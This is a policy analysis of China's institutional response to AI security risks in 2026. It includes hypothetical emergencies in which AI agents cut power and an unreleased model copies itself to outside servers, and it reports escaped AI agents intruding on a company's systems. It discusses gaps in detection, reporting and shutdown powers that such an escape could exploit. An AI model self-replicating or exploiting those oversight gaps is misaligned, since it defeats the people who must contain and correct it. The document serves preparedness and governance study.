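At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for new AI laws, technical systems to monitor risks, and mechanisms for emergency response. He had made much the same call in April 2025, but this time he also mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. In a DigiChina forum on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said this was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI, though he had raised it in January about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought the position of the remark in the speech also mattered, because Chinese leaders had usually left safety until the end. She linked the change to China's progress in AI, since safety had seemed a distant problem when Chinese models were far behind.

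It is less clear what Xi was worried about. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and Arcesati was not sure that the leadership feared AI systems pursuing aims their developers never intended. Even so, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish.

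For the conference, the CAC published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents, and the NDRC published an action plan for international cooperation on AI development. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina describes both as aimed largely at developing countries. Xi had again asked for an emergency system, but the published accounts again do not specify which agency was to build it.

### The warnings of September

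The clearest official warnings came within about a week in September. Concordia AI reported on 10 September that the CAC had flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI. Safety frameworks written under the CAC's guidance had included loss of control since 2024. The biological warning was further from the regulator's usual work on content and networks, which suggests that it considers any dangerous model capability partly its responsibility.

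Three days later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the CAC's journal. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) called it a rare official article. Chen named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, link them into an attack path and complete complex break-ins automatically. He said this posed serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking.

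He listed six dangers, with political security first and hacking among the others. He worried that "hostile forces" would use generative AI to spread rumours cheaply. He also wrote about espionage and leaked data, foreign restrictions on technology, the use of algorithms in governing society, and AI in war. He saw Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products as part of the problem. Most of this is traditional work for an intelligence service, and the article is not mainly a plan for dealing with dangerous models.

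Chen called for China to quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). It would include closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, specific laws on AI, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. The article does not specify which agency would run the platform. The MSS would be an obvious candidate if the main concern were foreign attacks, and the CAC would be one if the main concern were Chinese companies' models. Chen's request for closer coordination suggests that he thought the existing arrangements were still inadequate five months after Mythos appeared.

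On 14 September, TC260 released the third edition of its safety framework at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. Economic Daily reported that during the week Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, called AI-driven attacks a key variable for national cybersecurity because they were intelligent, automated and hard to see. His description was close to Chen's, but he gave it at a technical forum where companies were showing their products.

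By then, a small team of programmers in California had also said it used AI to build a self-spreading program, or "worm", that could have compromised millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, a Hürriyet Daily News article that used AFP's reporting, described the team's claim and argued that the hacking ability of the best models was moving Beijing's attention from deepfakes and child safety towards national security.

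### October to December

The concern also extended to China's own models. By early July, officials had reportedly met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to their models (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*). By 29 October, China had new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open models. Export controls could keep a dangerous model from foreign hackers, or they could simply protect Chinese technology from competitors. In July, Arcesati had found it unclear which of these Beijing wanted from restrictions on access.

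Open models make the choice harder, because defenders need them too. The Straits Times reported that when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July, it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from Z.ai, after more restricted American models proved less useful. Chinese developers cite such work to argue for openness, but developers were also becoming more careful. Concordia AI reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September, a new safety department at ByteDance in mid-October, and curbs on cyber offence for Moonshot's Kimi later that month. The reports do not indicate that an agency ordered any of these steps.

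The PHP flaws in October gave agencies a reason to act within hours. MIIT and the police issued separate warnings about them, much as agencies had with OpenClaw. In November, Xi and Trump agreed that their countries needed to coordinate more closely on AI's security risks. In December, the police published the results of their own inspections of AI services. None of this appears to have put one agency in charge of the threat Chen had described.

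### Who coordinated the response

Most of the official steps were preparation or warning:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted or spoke | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 6 May | CAC | Wider clean-up campaign | Enforcement of its own rules |
| 8 May | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Guidelines on AI agents | Preparation |
| 18 May | CNCERT, guided by the CAC and others | Security testing initiative | Preparation |
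| 13 July | MIIT's industrial security centre | Safety benchmark | Preparation |
| July | Xi Jinping | Call for monitoring and emergency response | Instruction to prepare |
| By 10 September | CAC | Loss of control and biological risks | Warning |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, MSS | Article on AI risks | Warning and call to prepare |
| 14 September | TC260, guided by the CAC | Third safety framework | Preparation |
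| Mid-September | Wang Jingtao, CAC | Speech on AI-driven attacks | Warning |

If any body coordinated the response, it was probably the CAC. It signed the May guidelines first, helped guide CNCERT's tests, oversaw the framework and published Chen's article, although publishing a minister's article gives it no authority over his ministry. Within three days in September, the CAC flagged new risks, Chen named American models and TC260 prepared to release its framework. The annual calendar could explain some of this timing without a planned campaign, because TC260 updates the framework every September and officials are expected to talk about threats during the annual cybersecurity week.

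The agencies may instead have divided the work. The MSS warned about foreign capabilities, CNCERT prepared to test security, MIIT's institutes dealt with industry, and the NDRC looked after development and cooperation abroad. This matches their ordinary duties fairly well, but a deliberate division should have reduced the duplication between the three testing programmes. It should also have made an agency publicly responsible for the most urgent task Mythos created, finding the flaws in Chinese infrastructure before an attacker did. The companies behind Rock Shield took on that task more visibly than any ministry.

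The public evidence best supports a third explanation, that each agency mostly extended what it was already doing. The CAC widened an existing campaign and had a framework updated. CAICT ran another round of assessments, and MIIT's industrial centre apparently built its benchmark from a familiar list of risks. The May guidelines are the main exception, because three agencies had to agree on a text about a new kind of system. They show that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT can cooperate on policy, which fits the NDRC's reported role as coordinator. But writing guidelines is slow and does not require any agency to take orders.

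Much of the coordination could have happened in secret. The Central National Security Commission could have discussed Mythos in April and given each agency a task, and the public would have seen roughly the same announcements. Security agencies would have good reason not to publicise a search for flaws in the power grid. Chen's call for closer coordination is some evidence against a well-organised secret effort, but it is not conclusive, because Chinese officials often call for more coordination even where some exists.

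The clearest change from the earlier software cases is that the MSS spoke more publicly about AI risks. It is unclear whether the ministry issued any public warning about OpenClaw. By September, its minister, Chen, had published an article in the internet regulator's journal explaining AI risks and proposing a national system to control them. This gives the MSS a stronger claim to be consulted when an AI threat seems to come from abroad. But one article is weak evidence of a lasting shift, and it does not show that the ministry gained any power over other agencies. The MSS did not sign the May guidelines, and Chen's article was not an order.

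The case is a weak test of who would command an emergency response, because nobody in China had to command one. Mythos belonged to a foreign company, no attack on China was publicly attributed to it, and the government declared no emergency. The CAC had no Chinese service to suspend, and the police had no servers to seize. Agencies that were slow to organise joint tests in May might still have moved quickly in an emergency such as a blackout.

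The threat from American models was also partly domestic. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude for an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, according to Martin. A warning about foreign powers would do little to help officials find such a group, and the police in Hunan might have been better placed than the MSS to find it.

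## Who would lead in three hypothetical emergencies

Nobody in China had to take command when Mythos appeared, so this section considers three hypothetical emergencies in which someone would. In the first, AI agents cut the power in two provinces. In the second, an unreleased model copies itself to outside machines but does no visible harm. In the third, an outbreak turns out to come from a pathogen that someone designed with AI help. Each step in the response is labeled "rule" if a published text settles it, "precedent" if something similar has happened, and "inference" if it is an informed guess.

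### Case 1 (hypothetical): AI agents cut the power in two provinces

At two o'clock on a January morning, AI agents break into the systems that control the grid in Hebei and Shanxi, and 4 million households lose power. At first nobody knows that AI agents caused the outage, and nobody knows who sent them.

The grid's dispatchers would notice within seconds, because they watch the load on the network all night (inference). They would see a blackout. China has had a national plan for large blackouts since at least 2005. Under the 2015 version, officials grade a blackout by how much load the grid has lost and how many customers are without power, Xinhua reported. The cause does not affect the grade, so they could classify the event quickly (rule). The plan lists natural disasters, power accidents and damage from outside as causes, then adds "and so on", which leaves room for a cyberattack. The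 blackout plan of Baotou, a city in Inner Mongolia, was revised in December 2025 and has almost the same list, which doesn't mention cyberattacks either. Once engineers found the intruder, the event would also be a cybersecurity incident, which is the CAC's field, and a crime, which is a police matter.

A power company that sees a large blackout coming must tell the local authorities and warn its major customers, according to the State Council's *China issues emergency plan for massive blackouts* (2015) (rule). It must also report an attack on critical infrastructure to its industry's regulator and the police within an hour (rule). That regulator, the National Energy Administration under the NDRC, has general charge of the response to large blackouts. Under the power industry's cybersecurity measures, it also supervises network security and decides which of the industry's systems count as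 critical. The regulator would therefore probably be the first body in Beijing to know about both the blackout and the break-in (inference). The CAC would hear from the regulator up to half an hour later, and is less clearly the default lead here than in an attack on an ordinary company.

The two provincial governments would command at first, because the 2015 plan puts the province in charge at the two highest levels of response, while the energy administration guides and coordinates (rule). When a blackout crosses a boundary, the governments involved are supposed to set up a cooperation mechanism, which Shanxi and Hebei would have to do in the middle of the night. Neither province outranks the other, so if the agents were moving from Shanxi's systems into Hebei's, Hebei could ask Shanxi to disconnect but could not order it to.

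By the first evening, a national headquarters would probably have taken command (inference). The 2015 plan allows for one with 27 member bodies, including the NDRC, the Party's Propaganda Department and the police. The choice of commander would show what the leaders thought was happening, since a vice-premier would be the natural choice for a blackout and Cai Qi for a cyberattack.

The supporting bodies would do familiar jobs. CNCERT would trace the agents, the police would investigate, MIIT would deal with the carriers, and MEM and the health authorities would look after people in cold homes and in hospitals running on generators. The rules set out this division of work, but how well it would go is a matter of inference. The blackout plans do not prepare all of these bodies for an intruder. A regional vice-chairman commands Inner Mongolia's blackout headquarters, and his deputies include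 the heads of two grid companies, according to a membership list that seems to predate the 2018 reforms. The cyberspace office belongs to the propaganda department, and its job is to release information, guide public opinion and control what people post. The State Council suggests experts in electric power, meteorology, geology and hydrology for the advisory panels, but does not mention computer security.

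The grid companies could disconnect the infected systems themselves, under the direction of the local authorities (rule). MIIT could have the carriers block the addresses the agents were using, and the CAC could suspend the model behind them if it was a public Chinese service (rule). But the attackers might be running an open model on their own machines, and then the CAC would have no service to suspend. In November 2025 CAICT, MIIT's research institute, published tests of 15 open Chinese coding models. AI Safety in China reported that people without expertise got working attack code in about a third of attempts, and models have improved considerably since.

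News of a blackout this large would reach the central government almost automatically. Under Baotou's plan, the regional government reports any major or especially major blackout to the State Council and organises the response as Beijing requires (rule). The Central National Security Commission would probably also become involved if there were signs of a foreign attack (inference).

Finding the cause of the blackout is the most likely source of delay (inference). Each province might spend the morning repairing what it assumed was a local fault, and engineers who restored power through compromised systems could lose it again. Officials could then disagree about what to do with the control systems. The governors would want them running, the police would want to preserve evidence, and CNCERT might want to watch the intruder for a few more hours.

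### Case 2 (hypothetical): an unreleased model copies itself

On a Friday evening, an engineer at an AI company in Hangzhou finds that a model still in testing has copied itself to rented servers in Guizhou and Singapore. The copies are running but have not attacked anything, and nobody outside the company has noticed.

The developer's engineers would most likely be the first to know (inference). The cloud companies might notice an unusual new customer, but a customer that rents a lot of computing power and pays for it is not very suspicious. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, with help from the authorities, should watch their machines for signs that a model is replicating. No published Chinese rule appears to require this monitoring.

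No legal category clearly fits (inference). China's emergency rules are mostly triggered by damage, but here the rented servers are working normally and the network is undamaged. There are no victims, so no hospital or bank will report an incident. The Interim Measures do not cover the model because the public cannot use it yet. MIIT's rules on malicious programs come closest, but whether they apply is arguable.

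The only people who know about the escape also have reasons to delay reporting it. The company hopes to register the model with the CAC next month, and a report could delay the launch, frighten investors and embarrass the city that helped pay for its computers. The engineers may think they can delete both copies over the weekend and have nothing left to report. Hiding an escape that later ended in disaster would probably ruin the company, but that danger is more distant and uncertain than the embarrassment of reporting, which would start on Monday.

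The West has this problem too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives almost the same example, a model that escapes but does not then improve itself, and calls the result an "ambiguous risk state". The leading Western companies' safety policies have no explicit trigger or procedure for it. Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, have drawn up procedures for detecting and containing such a model, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these procedures focus on Western institutions.

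The first report would therefore be more or less voluntary. The Emergency Response Law requires anyone who finds signs of an emergency to report them (rule), but a company's lawyer could argue that a model doing nothing visible on a server is not such a sign. If the company did call, it would probably choose the provincial cyberspace office, which it knows from registering earlier models (inference). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American company loses control of a model and the worried employees don't know whom to contact. An engineer in Hangzhou could have to choose among the cyberspace office, MIIT's provincial office and the police, with none of them obviously right.

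The CAC would most likely lead the response (inference). It has publicly warned about loss of control, it guides the committee that wrote the safety framework, and it has CNCERT's engineers. MIIT could act first if its lawyers decided the model was a malicious program, and the MSS could claim the case if anyone suspected that a foreign spy had helped the model escape. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could help examine the copies, but everyone would depend on the developer's engineers.

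CAICT might not treat the call as urgent. According to AI Safety in China, the institute's November 2025 safety report ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority" because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It may have changed its mind after the escapes of summer 2026, but an official who looked up the ranking that Friday night could take it as a reason to wait until morning.

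The quickest shutdown might come from the cloud company in Guizhou, which could close the account without government involvement (inference). The government's own powers are less certain to apply. MIIT could have the addresses blocked if the malicious program rules applied (rule, but arguable). The CAC can suspend a public service, but this case doesn't involve one. The police can seize servers in a criminal case, but no person has broken into anything. No Chinese agency could order the server in Singapore to stop, so somebody would have to persuade the cloud company or the Singaporean government to shut it down.

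Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led work on one of the model AI laws, has proposed a more direct power: a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He is concerned about superintelligent systems that could threaten human survival, but the power could also cover an escaped model. His proposal suggests that current law doesn't clearly provide this power. He also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers did not agree on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

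The Party centre would probably become involved only if the situation changed, for example if the copies multiplied, a scientist the leaders trusted told them the danger was serious, or the US government called about the server in Singapore (inference). A foreign warning could well reach the leadership before the company's own report.

Delay is most likely inside the company, before the government hears of the event (inference). It could easily last the whole weekend. A second delay could follow in Hangzhou, where provincial officials would have to decide whether to wake someone in Beijing over an event with no damage to report.

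### Case 3 (hypothetical): an outbreak from a pathogen designed with AI help

A hospital in Chengdu admits nine people with the same severe lung disease, and within ten days patients appear in three other cities. Laboratories find a new virus. Weeks later, the police arrest a man who had used an AI model to help design it.

Doctors and disease control staff would notice the disease first, as they did in Wuhan (precedent). Even without knowing about the AI model, they would treat it as a public health event, and the hospital would have two hours to report it through the direct reporting system (rule).

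Existing law also fits this case best. The Biosecurity Law, passed in October 2020, covers new infectious diseases, bioterrorism and the threat of biological weapons, according to JURIST's *New China biosafety law seeks to prevent infectious disease spread* (2020). The law would therefore still apply if an apparent natural outbreak became a suspected attack (rule). If the man had meant to spread terror, the event would also be a social safety event, and the police would have a claim to lead (inference).

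Article 10 of the Biosecurity Law makes the "central leading body for national security" responsible for deciding and coordinating biosecurity work, according to China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), an English text of the law's main provisions. As in the National Security Law, this body is presumably the Party's Central National Security Commission. The amended law of April 2024 kept the arrangement, according to LexisNexis China's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024).

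Under Article 10, the same body sets up a National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism. Its members are the departments for health, agriculture, science and technology, and foreign affairs, together with parts of the military. It has an office for daily work and a committee of experts, and every province must have a similar mechanism. It does several things that would matter in this case:

- It runs a national system for monitoring biological risks and issuing alerts.
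- It runs an information platform to which departments must submit their biosecurity data.
- When there is a major new disease or an unexplained incident, it organises the investigation, traces the source and establishes what kind of event it is.
- It assesses the effects and recommends what to do.

The mechanism coordinates and investigates, but the law does not clearly put it in command of the emergency response. Government departments act under their own emergency plans and "unified arrangements", and the armed forces take part on the orders of the Central Military Commission. Central departments join the response at once, while local governments control the disease in their own areas, according to the National Health Commission's *Governments to cooperate to reduce biosecurity risks* (2020). The National Health Commission would lead at first, because the general plan makes it responsible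 for health emergencies (rule). If the disease spread widely, a temporary central group would probably take over, as one did in January 2020 (precedent).

China Daily's text does not list the police, the MSS or the CAC as members of the mechanism, though other departments keep their own biosecurity duties and could presumably join. Leaving them out could slow the discovery that AI was involved. Doctors would have the virus, the police might have the suspect's laptop, and an AI company might have a record of his conversations. The company would have little reason to treat the conversations as biosecurity data, so they might never reach the information platform. Experts tracing the source could work out that a person had altered the virus and still not know that a model had helped him.

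China's AI specialists may not have prepared much for this either. CAICT's 2025 report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks. AI Safety in China described the omission as surprising because the institute's president had earlier called these risks important. A government white paper on arms control published the same month warned about AI and dual-use chemicals, but its section on biology did not mention AI. At least one regulator, the CAC, did flag biological risks in September 2026.

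Once the link was clear, the CAC could suspend the model if it was a public service (rule). Biosecurity inspectors can enter premises, copy records, seal sites and seize equipment connected with suspected violations, which would be enough to close the man's laboratory and might extend to his computers (rule). These measures would not stop the outbreak, but they could prevent a second one. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, has warned about people who retrain models to remove their safety limits. If the suspect had retrained an open model to do this, there would be no central service to suspend.

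The Party centre would get involved sooner than it did in 2020, partly because the law already gives its national security body a role and partly because officials remember the Wuhan outbreak (inference). It would get involved almost at once if there were evidence that someone had made the virus on purpose.

The link to AI might take weeks to find (inference). The hospital's first report could also be delayed, for the same reasons as in Wuhan (precedent). The Biosecurity Law could make that delay worse, because it reserves the release of major biosecurity information for the mechanism's members and forbids anyone to spread false information. A doctor who remembered how the Wuhan police treated Li Wenliang might hesitate to warn colleagues about an unconfirmed disease.

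### The three cases compared

| Step | 1. Blackout in two provinces | 2. Escaped model | 3. AI-designed pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to notice | Grid dispatchers (inference) | Developer's engineers (inference) | Doctors and disease control staff (precedent) |
| Legal category | Large blackout, later also a cybersecurity incident and a crime (rule) | None that clearly fits (inference) | Public health event under the Biosecurity Law (rule), perhaps terrorism later (inference) |
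| First report | Power company to local authorities, the energy regulator and the police (rule) | Largely voluntary, probably to the provincial cyberspace office (inference) | Hospital to the disease reporting system (rule) |
| Likely lead | Two provinces, with the energy regulator coordinating (rule), then a national headquarters (inference) | CAC (inference) | National Health Commission (rule), then a central group (precedent) |
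| Supporting bodies | CAC, MPS, MIIT, MEM and health authorities (rule) | CNCERT, MIIT, CAICT and the developer (inference) | Biosecurity mechanism and military (rule), MPS and CAC (inference) |
| Who can order a shutdown | Local authorities for the grid, MIIT for addresses, CAC for a public model (rule) | MIIT, if the model is a malicious program (rule, but arguable) | CAC for a public model (rule), nobody for copies of an open one (inference) |
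| What brings in the Party centre | The size of the blackout (rule for the report to the State Council), signs of a foreign attack (inference) | Spreading copies, a trusted scientist or a foreign warning (inference) | Wide spread (precedent) or proof of intent (inference) |
| Likeliest delay | Finding the common cause (inference) | Inside the company (inference) | The first warning (precedent) and the link to AI (inference) |

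### Does divided authority slow the response?

One view is that so many agencies with partial authority would be slow to recognize an AI emergency and would then argue about who was in charge. Asia Society describes China's AI governance as "fragmented by design" and finds that when an issue touches many priorities, many institutions can claim it but none is clearly responsible for it. Zhou Hui, writing from inside China, similarly blames the existing rules for poor coordination and unclear authority.

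The opposite view is that which agency leads matters little in a crisis, because the Party centre can overrule any ministry within hours, and that having several agencies watch for trouble is better than having one. There is good evidence for this view too. Trains stopped leaving Wuhan eight hours after the city announced that it would close. MIIT learned of the Log4j flaw from someone else when Alibaba Cloud did not report it.

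The strength of each view depends on the phase of the emergency. Overlap helps agencies notice a danger that many people can see. Several agencies would learn of a blackout or an insecure agent on thousands of laptops by different routes, so one slow agency would not keep the others from finding out. Overlap doesn't help in the second case, because adding agencies doesn't make it more likely that any of them will see evidence held only on one company's servers.

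The critics of divided authority have a stronger argument about the difficulty of recognising what an event is. In the first case, the energy regulator could connect the evidence because it happens to supervise both the power supply and the industry's networks. No agency supervises all the relevant areas in the outbreak, where the virus, the suspect and the chat records would be in three different places. China has a body for tracing the source of a disease, but it appears to have none for tracing an accident or attack back to an AI model.

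Overlap between the agencies could both help and hinder the next phase, getting the warning to the top. The agencies reach the leadership by separate routes, so one timid official could not suppress a warning. But the leaders might receive several different accounts. If the CAC reported a runaway model, the MSS a foreign attack and MIIT a software fault, it would seem sensible to them to wait for a clearer picture.

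The second view is strongest once the leaders have decided to act. They could put one person in charge and move police, engineers and equipment between provinces, and no ministry would openly refuse. The claim about "hours" is true from that decision onwards. In 2020 it took 24 days to reach that point, and the fast response afterwards did not make up for the delay. Such a delay would be more serious with AI, because an agent could do most of its damage before the leaders met.

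Divided authority could cause trouble again when the response ends. Under the general emergency plan, whoever starts a response also ends it. In the blackout scenario, the provinces could declare the emergency over when power returned, while the CAC was still looking for the agents.

The division of responsibility for AI seems to suit Xi Jinping. Asia Society argues that since the 2022 Party congress he has balanced senior leaders' responsibilities against one another instead of putting one of them in charge of all AI matters. Smaller changes that leave existing responsibilities in place are therefore more likely than the obvious solution, a single powerful AI agency.

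### Cheap remedies

Research on AI emergencies outside China has produced several low-cost remedies. Wasil and colleagues studied the American government using three scenarios similar to these: loss of control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign group, and users who get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They recommend clearer responsibilities for each agency, a hotline with trained staff, and regular drills. Mengesha looked at nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure, and found that all three fields decide before a crisis starts who will call the others together.

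*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' arrangements, has a checklist of four items: an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit arrangements between agencies, exercises with an AI scenario since 2024, and real AI incidents handled since 2024. China partly meets the first through TC260's voluntary guide for companies, and its response to OpenClaw arguably counts towards the last. It has no published arrangement between agencies specifically for AI emergencies, and it is unclear whether it has held a joint exercise with an AI scenario.

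Naming a lead agency would be the simplest improvement, since it would take only a sentence in a plan. China already has a named lead for blackouts, network incidents and disease, but not for AI. The sentence could make the CAC responsible for calling the other agencies together whenever AI may be involved and nobody is sure what has happened, until the State Council or the Party decides otherwise. It would not have to settle who commands in the end. MIIT and the police might object, but they would lose less than they would to a new ministry.

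China is about halfway to a single reporting point. Companies can report cybersecurity incidents through CNCERT, anyone can call the police, and the general emergency plan encourages local authorities to try out a unified system for receiving emergency reports. None of these was set up for an engineer who is worried about a model that has not yet caused an incident. A hotline would need someone on duty who understood the call, and it would need to make people less afraid to call. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, includes the useful principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. China's cybersecurity rules offer lighter penalties to companies that report promptly, but only if they admit there was an incident.

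Joint drills should be easy for China because it already holds many. Officials can face discipline if they fail to hold the regular exercises their plans require, but this does not cover AI drills because there is no plan for AI. The agencies could rehearse without waiting for a plan. A province could run its usual blackout exercise and reveal halfway through that AI agents had caused the blackout. The health authorities could do the same in an outbreak exercise to test whether participants contact the CAC.

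Mengesha's own proposal is more ambitious. A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in each one and what would trigger their response. The authority would then look for gaps and contradictions. Companies may resist because written commitments would limit their freedom later. China has no public equivalent, but the exercise could be useful even if only the ministries took part and kept the results secret. For example, it could show before an emergency that the CAC and MIIT both planned to take charge of an escaped model, or that neither did.

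Yunnan's guide to lesser blackouts offers a model for handling AI events that have not yet done any damage. It covers blackouts that fall short of the national thresholds but still seriously disrupt local life, such as when the province loses between 3 and 5 per cent of its load, or when a smaller failure happens at a sensitive time or place. Its drafters explained that the national grades dated from 2011 and no longer matched what people expected. A similar guide for AI could have a single trigger, such as a model running on a machine its developer did not choose, and require only a phone call.
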